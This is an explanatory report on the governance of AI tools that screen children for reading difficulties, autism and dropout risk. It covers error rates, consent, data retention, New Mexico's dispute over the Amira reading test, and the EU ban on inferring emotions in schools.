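# Safeguards for AI that continuously assesses children: errors, consent, data and human review

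## How AI systems assess children and flag possible needs

Schools and clinics use AI systems to look for children who may have a developmental or learning need, such as dyslexia, autism or a risk of not finishing school. Some systems score a recording of a child reading aloud. Others analyse video of a toddler, or search school records for patterns that earlier dropouts shared. They all produce flags, which mark a child as possibly having a need and deserving attention. Many assess the same child repeatedly, over a school year or an entire school career. Arguments about how to govern these systems concern how often the flags are wrong, what harm the errors do, who gave permission, how long the data is kept and whether anyone checks the results.

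### From signal to action

The assessment starts with a signal, such as speech, video, clicks on a screen or a school record. Software reduces the signal to features, which are measurements it can compare across children, and a model combines the features into a score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system flags the child. A person then reads the flag, and that person or another decides whether to offer tutoring, refer the child to a specialist or do nothing.

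SenseToKnow is a tablet app designed to detect early signs of autism. Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping*, tested it on 475 toddlers at routine check-ups. The child watches short films and plays a bubble-popping game while the tablet's front camera records. In every frame, software locates 49 points on the child's face and estimates the angle of the head and the direction of the gaze. It uses this data and the child's touches to calculate 23 features, including how long the child faces the screen, how often they blink and how quickly they respond to their name. A machine-learning model, trained on children whose diagnoses the researchers knew, combines the features into one score. The app also calculates a confidence score for the prediction, and a quality score that drops when features are missing, so that staff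 can tell whether to repeat the session.

People can do some of the measuring for an AI system. The algorithm in Canvas Dx, an autism diagnostic device for young children, works from three questionnaires, completed by the parent, the clinician and an analyst who has watched home videos, according to *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*.

People also choose the threshold, and their methods differ. Amira Learning's *Amira ISIP Assess Technical Guide*, which covers a reading test that uses speech recognition, compares several cut-offs and recommends the 30th percentile of the company's national norms. At that cut-off, the test flags a child whose score falls in the lowest 30 percent for the grade and season. Nevada instead compares students with others in the state. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) explains that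 the state scores each student on the likelihood of graduating on time and, around 1 October, marks the lowest fifth as at risk. This method flags about a fifth of students every year, so if every student in Nevada improved by the same amount, the same students would still be flagged.

Nevada's score comes from Infinite Campus, a company that supplies record-keeping software to schools. Elsewhere, the software lets staff change the risk cutoffs themselves. By default, according to the manual, Infinite Campus' *Early Warning*, the lowest 5 percent of students count as high risk and those from there up to the 21st percentile as medium risk. If a counsellor enters other figures, the list of students changes to match.

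Some systems can return an indeterminate result, which is neither yes nor no. Canvas Dx, an autism diagnostic tool, does this when the evidence does not support a confident answer. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reports that the device also sorts these cases into low, moderate and high likelihood of autism, so a clinician still gets some information from them.

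The response to a flag varies even more. Infinite Campus' *Responsible Data Use and Transparency* states that the company's score makes no decision about any student, that educators should weigh it with other information, and that the school or district is responsible for what follows. Nevada uses the same score in its school funding formula. In fiscal year 2025, districts received an extra $3,294 for each flagged student who did not already draw funding as an English learner or through special education. Wisconsin ran a dropout-prediction system from 2012 to 2023. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores.

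Human review means that a person with the power to change the outcome checks a flag, or the absence of one, before any decision is based on it. A staff member who only sees a red mark on a dashboard has not reviewed it. Amira makes such review possible by letting teachers override its scoring.

### The main kinds of system

Some AI programs listen to a child read into a microphone, mark each word as right or wrong, and calculate speed and accuracy. They are appealing because a teacher can listen to only one child at a time. Casap's *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* recounts that New Mexico officials turned to one such program, Amira, in 2025. Amira also produces a dyslexia risk index from 1 to 99, with a label of "low risk" or "at risk". Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) describes LitLab, which has children record themselves reading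 phonics stories and shows teachers the scores on a dashboard.

Autism tools work mostly from video, either from a tablet's camera (SenseToKnow) or from clips that parents film at home (Canvas Dx). Arslan and Gül (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)*, count two devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Canvas Dx and EarliPoint. Others are still research projects. Pappas (2026), in *How AI could make autism screening more accessible*, describes one from the University of Pennsylvania and the Kennedy Krieger Institute that measures how well a child copies simple body movements in ordinary video.

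Early warning systems require no input from the child and estimate the chance of promotion or graduation by comparing a student's school record with those of past students. Nevada's score draws on about 70 data points. These include attendance, grades and behaviour, but Infinite Campus also uses the number of addresses a student has had and how long the family has lived at the current one. The Kentucky Department of Education, which offers the tool from kindergarten to grade 12, describes it as sensitive to changes in a student's record, such as who lives in the household.

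Triage in child health checks is the least developed of these uses. Dutch youth health services track children against 75 milestones from birth to age four. For *AI in Childhood Development Monitoring*, van Dommelen, Frans and colleagues interviewed 28 parents, professionals and managers about adding AI analysis of video and speech. Parents and managers liked the idea of fewer visits for healthy children and more time for those the AI picked out. The Dutch services do not yet use such a system. In Australia, a simpler automated check called Watch Me Grow sends parents a questionnaire, followed by another if they report concerns, and then sends the result to the parent and the family doctor. *Can we do better in identifying child developmental conditions early?* describes a trial of it across 40 practices.

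### Screening, diagnosis and the arithmetic of errors

A screener is a quick test that many children take so that adults can find those who need a closer look. The CDC, the US public health agency, notes in *MythBusters for Healthcare Providers* (2024) that many developmental screeners take less than 15 minutes and that staff without full professional training can give many of them. Diagnosis is more involved. In the Washington clinic where Resnik and colleagues worked, a developmental paediatrician spent about an hour with each child, interviewed the caregiver, reviewed the medical history and then judged whether the child met the formal criteria for autism.

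Most home-based autism apps are screening tools. *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism* explains that they give a probability that helps clinics decide whom to see first. Canvas Dx is closer to a diagnostic tool. A clinician prescribes it for a child whose development already worries someone, not for every child in a nursery, and uses the result as one aid in reaching a diagnosis.

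A screener's quality depends on several quantities that people easily confuse. Amira's published accuracy for first-graders in autumn can illustrate them, using an example of 100 children who match the national average. A child counts as having the need if they finish the year in the lowest 20 percent on a separate reading test, NWEA MAP Growth. Amira Learning used this standard, which measures weak reading, not dyslexia.

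| | Children with the need | Children without the need | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 70 | 74 |
| All | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of assessed children who have the need, here 20 in 100. Sensitivity is the share of children with the need whom the system flags. Amira Learning reports a sensitivity of 0.82, so the system would flag about 16 of the 20 and miss the other 4, who are false negatives. Specificity is the share of children without the need whom the system does not flag. At the reported specificity of 0.87, the system would correctly leave about 70 of the 80 unflagged and wrongly flag the other 10, who are false positives.

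A parent whose child has been flagged wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. The positive predictive value (PPV) measures this as the share of flagged children who have the need. In the table, it is 16 out of 26, or about 62 percent. So a test that gets 86 of 100 children right can still be wrong about more than a third of the children it flags.

PPV also depends on the base rate. If only 5 of the 100 children had the need, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 4 correct flags and 12 false ones, and the PPV would fall to roughly a quarter. Base rates differ this much in practice. Among the toddlers who tried SenseToKnow at ordinary check-ups, 49 of 475 later received an autism diagnosis. In the Washington clinic, which sees children already referred by doctors, the figure was 19 of 28.

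A looser threshold catches more children who have the need but also flags more who don't. Perochon and colleagues chose the threshold that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a common rule that weights a percentage point of each equally. No formula can settle whether missing a child matters as much as a false alarm, because that depends on the consequences of each.

### What "continuous" means

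"Continuous" here means that the system assesses the same child repeatedly, at intervals ranging from a day to months, and carries the results forward. Hardly any of these systems monitors a child without pause.

Districts usually give Amira's test three times a year, at the beginning, middle and end. The software allows up to twelve testing periods, or about one a month, and some districts use the extra ones for children who are getting help. Practice sessions also update the overall reading score, so children are being assessed while they use the tutoring software. School-record systems update even more often. Infinite Campus' *Campus Early Warning White Paper 2019* (2019) describes risk scores that update daily. Watch Me Grow assesses children less often, and automatically reminds parents when their child reaches the next recommended age for assessment.

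Repeated testing changes the error rates in the table. Amira's specificity for first-graders is 0.87 in autumn, 0.88 in winter and 0.89 in spring. If errors on the three tests were independent, a child without the need would have about a 32 percent chance of at least one false flag during the year, against 13 percent for the autumn test alone. The real figure is probably lower, because the same children tend to get similar scores each time. Amira Learning found a correlation of 0.86 between first-graders' results on tests taken within two weeks of each other. Repeated testing also gives the school more chances to identify a child whom the autumn test misses. Much therefore depends on how the school treats a single flag among several clear results, and accuracy figures for one test are not enough to decide that.

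Flags also change from year to year. Tanner and colleagues found that between the 2022/23 and 2023/24 school years, changes in score alone removed 27 percent of Nevada's funded at-risk students from the list and added new students equal to 30 percent of it. After also accounting for students who moved or changed category, the total fell by less than 4 percent. Some of the students whose flags changed were surely doing better or worse. Others may have crossed the threshold because they were close to it or because other students' scores changed, and the counts do not separate these cases.

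Repeated assessment also creates a longer record than a single test. The Infinite Campus software plots a student's score over the past week, month or year. When a school first turns the tool on, it also calculates scores for earlier years, as far back as kindergarten, so a twelfth-grader can immediately have twelve years of past risk scores. Staff can put students on a watchlist and see how many colleagues are watching the same student.

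Families are likely to notice continuous assessment less than a scheduled test. When a test falls on a fixed day, the school has an obvious occasion to write home, and the child may well mention it. There is no such occasion when a score changes overnight because of two absences. Practice software falls in between, since the child knows about the reading but may not know it is being scored. How much families notice depends more on the type of data collected than on the use of AI. A parent who films a child for Canvas Dx or fills in a Watch Me Grow questionnaire almost certainly knows about the assessment.

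Under opt-in, the system assesses a child only if a parent agrees, while under opt-out it assesses the child unless a parent refuses. Assent is the child's own agreement, which adults seek in addition to the parent's consent. Permission for a single test covers one event, but with a continuous system, one signature in August might cover three tests or every practice session until June, and the parent needs to know which. The retention period is how long an organisation stores recordings, scores or flags before deleting them, so it determines how long after June the results can be used.

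A system's accuracy can also change after deployment because the model, the children or the setting has changed. This is called drift. Infinite Campus describes its predictive analysis as "ever-evolving", whereas Canvas Dx uses a locked algorithm, which stays as its makers built it. Locking prevents drift caused by changes to the model, but a clinic that begins to see younger children, or children with different difficulties, can still get different error rates from the same software.

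## New Mexico's AI reading screener, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 New Mexico's Public Education Department began requiring Amira, the reading test that scores children's speech, for every public-school child from kindergarten to second grade (mostly ages five to eight). A year later several districts were refusing to use the test, parents were crowding into school board meetings, and 35 state lawmakers had asked the department to require parents' consent. The objectors opposed software recording children's voices, and many were angry that they had learned of it so late, but few opposed testing young readers.

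### From Istation to Amira

Schools in the state previously tested young readers with software from Istation, which merged with Amira Learning in June 2024. Their joint product, Amira ISIP, combines Istation's test with speech recognition and automatic error detection, according to *AI in K-12 Education* (Ortiz, 2026), a staff briefing for the legislative committee that studies education policy.

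The department seems to have regarded the change as an upgrade to a test it already used. When it presented results to the committee in October 2025, the New Mexico Legislature's minutes listed the test as "Amira-ISIP, previously known as Istation". That continuity may help explain why the new software attracted little notice at first.

New Mexico had almost no rules for such a product. In April 2025 the Legislature asked for a study of AI in schools, and in May the department published guidance that schools do not have to follow. In July a working group recommended a statewide list of vetted AI tools, minimum requirements for safety and privacy, and a body to oversee them. It also advised lawmakers to delay major bills until 2027, because the 2026 session would last only 30 days. Amira became compulsory in August 2025.

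Schools also use the test to meet the department's requirement that they screen every first-grader for dyslexia. Amira Learning's *New Mexico Amira ISIP Assess User Manual SY2526* describes Amira as a state-approved screener. One session serves as the dyslexia screen, a broader check for reading difficulties and a benchmark for measuring progress. A district that stops using Amira has to find another way to do all three.

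New Mexico pays $2.7 million a year for Amira. The statewide test accounts for $1.4 million, and the rest covers tutoring, staff training, data analysis and other support. The company gave these figures to the *Albuquerque Journal*, whose story appears in *THURS*, the public radio station KUNM's news round-up for 27 August 2026.

### What a child does in a session

The child puts on a headset and meets a purple-haired cartoon character in glasses, also called Amira. Reading aloud is only part of the assessment. Amira Learning's *New Mexico Amira ISIP Assess & Amira Evaluar User Manual* (2026) lists these default tasks for the three compulsory grades, though the state and districts can change the selection.

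| Task | What the child does | Grades | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid naming | Names the items in a long list | K, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Letters | Names letters and gives their sounds | K, 1, 2 | 2 |
| Sounds in words | Splits a word into sounds, blends sounds into a word, or says a word with part of it removed | K, 1, 2 | 4 |
| Sound memory | Repeats made-up words | K, 1 | 1–2 |
| Listening | Answers questions about a passage they have heard | K, 1 | 3 |
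| Made-up words | Reads nonsense words | 1, 2 | 1 |
| Real words | Reads single words | K, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Spelling | Spells words | K, 1, 2 | 2–4 |
| Oral reading | Reads a passage aloud | 1, 2 | 2–4 |
| Comprehension | Answers questions about that passage | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Visual attention | Finds target pictures among similar ones | K, 1, 2 | 1 |

First-graders have the longest session, at 20 to 25 minutes. Kindergartners need about 15 minutes. They do not read a passage unless the district or state adds one, so their test is mostly about hearing and working with sounds.

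Speech models score the spoken tasks, and the software adjusts the difficulty to the child's performance, so two classmates may read different passages. At the end, the software gives an overall reading score and rates the child's risk of reading difficulties, including dyslexia, as low, some or high.

Ortiz's briefing, drawing on information from the department, reports 96 percent agreement between the software and human raters, and a correlation of 98 to 99 percent on measures of fluency. Those figures describe how well the software recognizes a child's speech. The software could recognize every word and still flag the wrong children if the test's tasks were poor indicators of dyslexia.

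The Spanish version, Amira Evaluar, has its own tasks. Teachers can assign a child the English test, the Spanish test or both, and can have the English test give its instructions in Spanish. Assigning both doubles the number of sessions but helps the teacher tell weak reading from unfamiliarity with English.

The state requires the usual three tests a year in all three grades, plus a monthly test for children who are not yet proficient. The monthly requirement probably applied to most first- and second-graders in Albuquerque, the state's largest district. Only 34 percent of first-graders and 39 percent of second-graders there were proficient at the end of May 2026, according to *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments* (Robbins, 2026).

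Some children use Amira far more often than the state requires, because the company also sells a tutoring program that listens to them practise. Jesse Jones, reporting for The Paper in Albuquerque, found that the district had extended weekly recorded sessions to third-graders and to four-year-olds in pre-kindergarten, neither of whom the state's requirement covers.

### Questions about vetting, and the first results

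Lawmakers and families raised concerns about Amira at a committee hearing in April 2026. In her briefing the next month, Ortiz wrote that it was unclear what vetting the department had done before adopting the test, or whom it had consulted. The department may still have vetted it, but the lack of a clear record is notable because the test was compulsory and the department had worked with three universities and held public sessions to write its general AI guidance.

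Ortiz also found that the state appeared to have no formal way to judge whether Amira was working. The department had built its data systems for its own operations, and they did not consistently support independent evaluation. New Mexico had no statewide standards for buying AI tools, no student privacy requirements specific to AI and no formal process for evaluating AI products in schools. To vet an AI tool well in 2025, the department would therefore have had to create its own standards for that review.

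Committee members differed on AI. Government Technology reported that Senator Ant Thornton, a Republican and retired aerospace engineer, saw a use for it in tailoring education to each child, with teachers acting more as coaches. In May 2026, Amira Learning published *Delivering Equity*, a paper defending the fairness of its scoring for children with accents and dialects, with particular attention to New Mexico.

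The Legislative Education Study Committee heard from the company and the department on 15 July. Its agenda (2026) scheduled an hour in Taos for Mark Angel, Amira Learning's founder and chief executive, and Lynn Vasquez, who manages assessment at the department. According to the department's report from that month, as quoted by Casap, Amira flagged 16.7 percent of first-graders for signs of dyslexia. The earlier screener had flagged 45 percent. In a class of 24, that is a drop from about 11 children flagged to 4.

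Casap, a former Google executive who supports the use of Amira, argues that the old test often flagged children because their first language was not English. If so, the new figure is a large improvement, since teachers can give each flagged child more attention when there are 4 instead of 11. But a lower flag rate can come from fewer false positives, more missed children or both.

Albuquerque also had encouraging results, with first- and second-graders recording their highest reading scores since at least 2021. The district's leaders repeatedly cited this progress as a reason to keep Amira. However, the state changed the test in 2025, which weakens the comparison because scores from before and after the change may not be fully comparable.

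### Districts refuse the test

Santa Fe's superintendent, Christine Griffin, told the school board on 30 July that the district would stop using Amira until the department gave it direction on student privacy. Parents there feared that the company was saving children's voices to train commercial products. If no direction came by 14 August, a week into the school year, Griffin planned to use i-Ready, which does not record voices and which the district already used for mathematics.

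Los Alamos followed within days. Its superintendent, Jennifer Guy, wrote publicly to the state's education secretary, Mariana Padilla, that the district could not fully answer families' questions about where the recordings were, how long they would stay there and who could listen to them. Los Alamos chose DIBELS, a reading test that a teacher gives in person.

Both replacements have drawbacks. DIBELS takes up the teacher time that automated listening saves. i-Ready avoids voice recordings but, without audio, presumably cannot catch errors in reading aloud. The districts accepted these drawbacks at least partly because they could not answer parents' questions about Amira. Guy also cited accuracy as a reason for the pause.

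Albuquerque kept using Amira. On 3 August its superintendent, Gabriella Durán Blakey, said that the district was just following the state's guidance and had to use Amira as its dyslexia screener. Parents pressed harder, and at a board meeting on 19 August campaigners presented nearly 800 signatures calling for an immediate halt, Jones reported. They raised concerns about the privacy of children's voices and possible bias against children who are not native English speakers. They also complained that the district's opt-out form did not mention AI, which makes it hard for parents to know what the form is for.

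Robbins spoke to Sally DeRadke, the mother of a child about to enter second grade in Albuquerque. DeRadke wanted her child assessed because testing catches delays and learning differences early, but she wanted it done by traditional methods. She said the district had collected her child's "biometric data" for a year without her knowledge or consent.

On 26 August Albuquerque, the state's largest district, announced a compromise. It would keep Amira but store test recordings for a much shorter time, and the tutoring program would score children's speech without recording it. Any family that did not want Amira could choose a paper-and-pencil test. In Ortiz's May briefing, the paper format had appeared only as an accommodation for children with individualized education programs, the plans that schools write for students in special education.

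In a similar dispute in Las Cruces, the district received written confirmation that earlier recordings of its students no longer existed (Willis, 2026, *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment’s future*). Board members and parents then also questioned the test's reliability, its use in classrooms and whether the state would keep it. Deleting the recordings addressed the privacy complaint, at least for the past year, but would not help a parent who thought the scores were wrong.

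By late August, 15 of the state's 89 districts and one charter school had refused Amira, some of them only until they received further guidance. Romero (2026), in *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools*, reported 18 refusals by 1 September, counting districts and charter schools together. The state has 100 charter schools, so this was slightly under a tenth of all districts and charter schools. The 18 included some large districts, such as Santa Fe, Farmington and Roswell. The count does not show how many children stopped using Amira, and it leaves out families who chose paper in districts that kept it.

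At the beginning of August, Santa Fe and Los Alamos were defying a state requirement. By 2 September, Romero was describing it as a requirement that districts could opt out of. Amira remained the state's standard test, but the department no longer insisted that districts use it.

### The lawmakers' letter and the replies

On 24 August, 35 lawmakers from both parties wrote to Padilla. They asked the department to tell parents more about Amira and what happens to children's information, and to require parental consent before any future data collection except in "extenuating circumstances". They wrote that Amira had already collected thousands of recordings "while many parents remained completely unaware".

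The lawmakers asked for an opt-in, which would protect children even if their parents never answered the school's letter. That goes well beyond what Albuquerque offered two days later, which was a paper test for families who ask for one. Albuquerque's offer is an opt-out, so it helps only parents who know there is something to refuse.

They also warned that the system's behaviour could change once the company trained it on children's voices, and wrote that it was unclear what further testing was under way. Linda Serrato, the Santa Fe Democrat who led the group, told the *Albuquerque Journal* that the cartoon character humanizes the software, and that young children need to learn what AI is and is not.

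Angel called the concern about changing behaviour "a complete misunderstanding", saying that the test stays the same throughout a school year. He said that the company collected data only at the department's direction and would stop at once if the department or the Legislature told it to. He described the data as "a nuisance" and said that recordings exist so that teachers can listen to them again. But the *Journal* also reported that the program uses students' voices to train its performance. Recordings can both help teachers and improve the product, and their value to teachers does little to answer parents who object to their use in training. Willis (2026), in *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers*, reported that the company was still disputing the lawmakers' account the following week, while Las Cruces and other districts tightened their safeguards.

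The department's spokesperson, Janelle Taylor García, told Romero that the department welcomed the Legislature's help in creating safeguards and planned to meet the lawmakers that week. She said that it had recently given districts more control over how long they keep recordings, including the option to save none, and that a paper version of the test was available. She also distinguished Amira from other kinds of AI, writing that it is a reading test with a single purpose and does not chat with students, generate content or make decisions about teaching.

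The distinction has little bearing on the lawmakers' letter, though it is fair and matters to anyone who imagines a six-year-old alone with a chatbot. The lawmakers complained about recordings, missing consent and accuracy that might change, and a speech-recognition test can raise all of those problems without using generative AI.

Taylor García also announced that the department was accepting proposals for reading and mathematics tests for future use, a step that could matter more than the rest. The department would judge proposals on technical quality, usefulness for teaching, privacy and security, and the needs of the state's schools. Amira could presumably compete, but it would be judged on published criteria, which is close to the vetting that Ortiz could not find in 2025.

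### From September to December 2026

On 23 September the department told lawmakers that students had made significant gains in reading over the previous year, modest gains in mathematics and none in science, according to KSFR's *Data shows New Mexico students making gains in literacy* (2026). Statewide gains cannot show whether Amira helped, because many other things affect how well children read and the state introduced Amira everywhere at once, leaving no schools without it for comparison. The districts that dropped the test in August could provide a comparison group, but they chose to leave and may differ from the rest in other ways.

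The dispute had meanwhile become part of a national one. New York City and Los Angeles restricted students' use of generative AI in September. Casap pointed out that these policies target tools like chatbots and that Amira is not one, but he expected officials in New Mexico and elsewhere to adopt the same reasoning. He worried that districts would abandon a screener that finds struggling readers early, in a state whose fourth-graders have the lowest reading scores in the country.

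The department then proposed a student data privacy rule. Willis (2026), in *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*, reported on 2 November that the rule would allow some training of AI on student data and would not apply to existing contracts. It would therefore not cover Amira's current contract, but it might cover one signed under the call for proposals. The department also said that Amira's recordings are not biometric voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker. Serrato had called the same recordings "biometric" in August, as had DeRadke.

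No statute yet requires the prior consent that lawmakers demanded. The Legislature's next regular session, which lasts 60 days, begins in January 2027. The working group had advised lawmakers to save their major AI bills for that session, and Serrato has called stronger guidance on AI a top priority for it.

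## The main views on what should govern these systems

People in the dispute over Amira disagree about what should have to happen before software scores a child, though hardly anyone objects to finding struggling readers early. Some would assess every child by default. Some would ask parents first, and some would treat the software as a medical test and leave the decision to a clinician. Others would avoid scoring individual children who can be helped without it, and would forbid some kinds of inference altogether. Few people hold any of these positions in a pure form.

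### Assess every child by default

If a school screens children only when an adult asks, a child needs an adult who knows what to look for and feels able to press the school. Parents who speak little English, work long hours or trust the school to notice may never ask, but testing every child would still include their children.

Casap argues for this from his own childhood. He grew up in Hell's Kitchen in New York, raised on welfare by a single mother from Argentina, and learned English at school. Teachers sorted children like him by gut feel, he writes, with "no audit trail". If a teacher mistakes a quiet child for a slow one, a parent has no record to challenge. Software records a dated score, and researchers can compare thousands of its flags with how the children later read. Casap adds that it picks up hesitations and swapped words that a busy teacher easily misses. New Mexico also has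 a legal reason to reach everyone, since a 2018 court order requires it to improve results for its most underserved students.

The officials and company defending the default rely on limits to what the software does and keeps. The state's education department told Romero that districts can delete recordings as often as daily. Mark Angel, Amira Learning's chief executive, promised lawmakers in a letter of 28 August that the company would never sell student data. According to Reason's *Invasion of the robot teachers* (2026), he also promised not to use New Mexico recordings "to build products for anyone else". That wording leaves some doubt about whether the company could use the recordings to improve Amira itself, which it sells in other states.

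Over 600 people in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, signed a petition to keep parents' right to opt their children out of digital devices during the school day. The district replied that it could not feasibly let hundreds of students opt out of technology essential to the curriculum, Fortune (2026) reported. That argument is weaker for a screener, because a school can replace a 20-minute reading test given three times a year far more easily than every laptop. New Mexico already has a paper version of Amira's test, according to Romero.

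Casap's case has two weak points. He likens resistance to Amira to refusing measles vaccines, with settled science on one side and fear on the other. But the science he cites, that children learn to read best through explicit teaching of phonics, doesn't show whether a particular speech-scoring product flags the right children. He also compares the software with a teacher's gut feeling, but Los Alamos replaced the software with DIBELS, a scored test given by teachers.

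The audit trail, the stronger part of his argument, also conflicts with the safeguards. If a district deletes a recording within days, a parent who disputes the score has no recording to check it against.

### Ask permission first, and offer an equal test

"I want my child assessed," Sally DeRadke, the Albuquerque mother, told Robbins, but she did not want an AI tool to do it. If an AI test is compulsory, parents like her cannot accept the assessment without the tool. Arguing that early screening is valuable does not address their objection, because they already agree that it is.

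Compulsion is central to the case for parental consent. Jennifer Guy, the Los Alamos superintendent, called a child's voice "effectively biometric data" in her letter to the state, and wrote that parents were rightly uneasy about a third party collecting and keeping it "as a condition of a state-mandated assessment". An adult who distrusts an app can delete it, but a six-year-old has to go to school and take the test, and cannot judge the company's terms. Asking for a parent's permission may be the only chance for someone to refuse on the child's behalf.

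Asking parents first also makes the school prepare. Elizabeth Nolan Brown, who wrote the Reason article and says she is far from an AI sceptic, complained that New Mexico worked out its safeguards after schools were already using Amira. If Los Alamos had needed each parent's signature in August 2025, it would have needed answers then to the questions about recordings that Guy still could not answer a year later.

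Promises about product training do not address the main fear of some families. Those afraid of the immigration authorities will care who holds recordings of their children, whatever the company's reason for keeping them. Jones reported that Stephanie Telles, a city councillor with a child at an Albuquerque elementary school, worried that outside developers could store children's voices without parental consent and so bypass local sanctuary guidelines, which are meant to protect immigrant families.

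The people who make these arguments want different things. The 35 lawmakers asked for an opt-in. DeRadke hoped for an opt-out, which would put the burden on parents. Ifeoma Ozoma, a technology-accountability advocate in Santa Fe who once worked on policy at Pinterest, built a website that helped parents there opt out. In The Maybe's podcast episode *Meet the Mom Winning Against AI in Schools w/ Ifeoma Ozoma*, she introduced herself as a parent and taxpayer "who cares about parental consent and transparency". According to the show notes, she is also working to have Amira banned. A ban would go beyond consent, since it would take the choice away from parents who like the tool.

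One objection to an opt-in is that the parents least likely to return a form may be the ones whose children most need the test. Giving an equal non-AI test to every child whose parent refuses or does not reply mostly addresses this, because no child goes without an assessment. But it takes more of teachers' time. If half the parents in a class of 24 did not return the form, the teacher would have to test 12 children by hand, and again in winter and spring.

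An equal alternative is also hard to provide. A paper test that comes two months later, or leads to less help, would penalize the families who choose it. Even a good substitute uses a different scale, so the school could not simply rank the two groups of children together.

### Treat the software as a medical test

On this view, clinicians would use every such system the way they use Canvas Dx, as one aid to diagnosis after someone has raised a concern about a child. Software would not score children nobody was worried about.

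Testing children only after someone raises a concern makes each flag more likely to be right. Suppose an autism test had a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.87. In a group like the one at the Washington clinic, where 19 of 28 children had autism, about 93 percent of its flags would be right. Among toddlers at ordinary check-ups, where 49 of 475 later received a diagnosis, about 42 percent would be right. The figures differ because autism is much less common in the second group, so quoting the clinic figure to the parents of all toddlers would badly mislead them. In practice the test's error rates may also differ between the groups, which is a reason to validate it separately for each use.

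Some clinicians argue for parts of this approach. In *A call for responsible innovation in pediatric health care*, Chamarthi, Kaur and Kashyap (2026) argue that clinicians' judgement should stay in charge throughout, a position they sum up as "augmentation, not automation". They want every AI tool used in children's care to be validated separately in children, because children's bodies, development and family circumstances differ from those of adults. For tools that analyse development, they want auditors to check whether the training data covers a wide enough range of incomes, genetic backgrounds and demographic groups. They also want new consent procedures that parents and sufficiently old children can understand, with a clear way to opt out.

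Chamarthi and colleagues support software that combines growth measurements, milestones and clinical observations from routine check-ups into a personal chart of each child's expected development, so that a paediatrician can spot small departures from it. The software would assess every child continuously, without waiting for a clinician to have a concern. A paediatrician can therefore insist on clinical judgement and still favour screening everyone.

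Waiting for a concern also brings back the problem that default screening is supposed to solve, because somebody has to notice the child first. The approach suits some flags better than others. An autism flag points towards a diagnosis that only a qualified clinician can make, whereas a flag for weak reading usually points towards extra reading lessons, which few people would want a doctor to have to approve. Dyslexia falls between the two, since schools screen for it and teach children who have it, but a screener cannot establish that a child has it.

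### Direct help to groups instead of scoring individuals

A different criticism of early warning systems is that they may not need to score individual children at all. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told García Mathewson, in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, that schools have to protect students' civil rights and privacy and keep their algorithms fair. One way to do all three, he said, is "using aggregate data where aggregate data will fulfill the purpose". Using only aggregate data would avoid stigmatizing students with individual risk scores.

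Juan Perdomo, who led a study of Wisconsin's dropout predictions, told García Mathewson that data on whole schools or districts predicts dropout there as reliably as data on individuals, and is more useful for deciding what to do. A state that learns a school is in trouble can send money or train the staff, but it is less obvious what a counsellor should do on learning that one 14-year-old has a 70 percent chance of graduating.

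Using race to score individual students is legally risky in the United States. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, explained that a government body may use race only in a way "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropout is surely a compelling interest. But a state that included race in a student's score, as Wisconsin did, would struggle to defend doing so if the score did not help the student.

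The argument is strongest where the help goes to an institution. Nevada scores individual students and then uses the flags to send extra money to their districts, so a formula based on each school's circumstances might work as well. The argument is much weaker for dyslexia or autism. Knowing that a school has many weak readers does not identify the particular child who cannot split a word into sounds and needs help. Perdomo's finding also depends partly on Wisconsin's schools, which are so segregated that the school a student attends reveals a lot about the student. School averages would probably predict less in a district with more mixed schools.

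### The European ban on inferring emotions in schools

Some critics would go further and forbid certain inferences about children even when the software might be accurate. The European Union has done this for emotions in Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act, which prohibits anyone from selling, introducing or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

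*Recital 44*, part of the Act's preamble, gives two main reasons for the ban. The first is that the systems are unreliable and may discriminate, because emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within the same person. The second is the imbalance of power between a school and its students, which makes such an intrusive technology more dangerous there. *Teaching without emotions*, a commentary on the ban, adds that probabilistic claims about a student's inner state directly affect the student's daily life. Better software might one day remove the first objection, but it would not change the imbalance of power.

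Parental consent does not lift the European ban, since the Act makes exceptions only for medicine and safety. A parent in Spain therefore cannot authorize a school to track whether a child is bored, whereas the New Mexico lawmakers consider recording acceptable if a parent signs a consent form.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the prohibition in February 2025. It interprets the prohibition as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or of behaviour such as voice, facial expression, posture or typing rhythm. The Commission's examples, applied here to a student, show which inferences the prohibition covers.

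| What the system does | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Notes that the student is smiling | No |
| Concludes from the smile that the student is happy | Yes |
| Concludes from voice or gestures that the student is furious | Yes |
| Infers an emotion from how the student types | Yes |
| Infers an emotion from the words of an essay | No, because text is not biometric data |
| Detects pain or fatigue | No, because these are physical states |

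The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies to students of any age and every type of education. It binds both the company that supplies the software and the school that uses it. But it would not cover most of the systems that flag children's needs. Amira uses a child's voice to mark reading errors, not to judge mood. SenseToKnow measures a toddler's face and gaze to estimate the likelihood of autism, which is not an emotion. A nursery that used the same camera to report which children seemed anxious would probably break the law.

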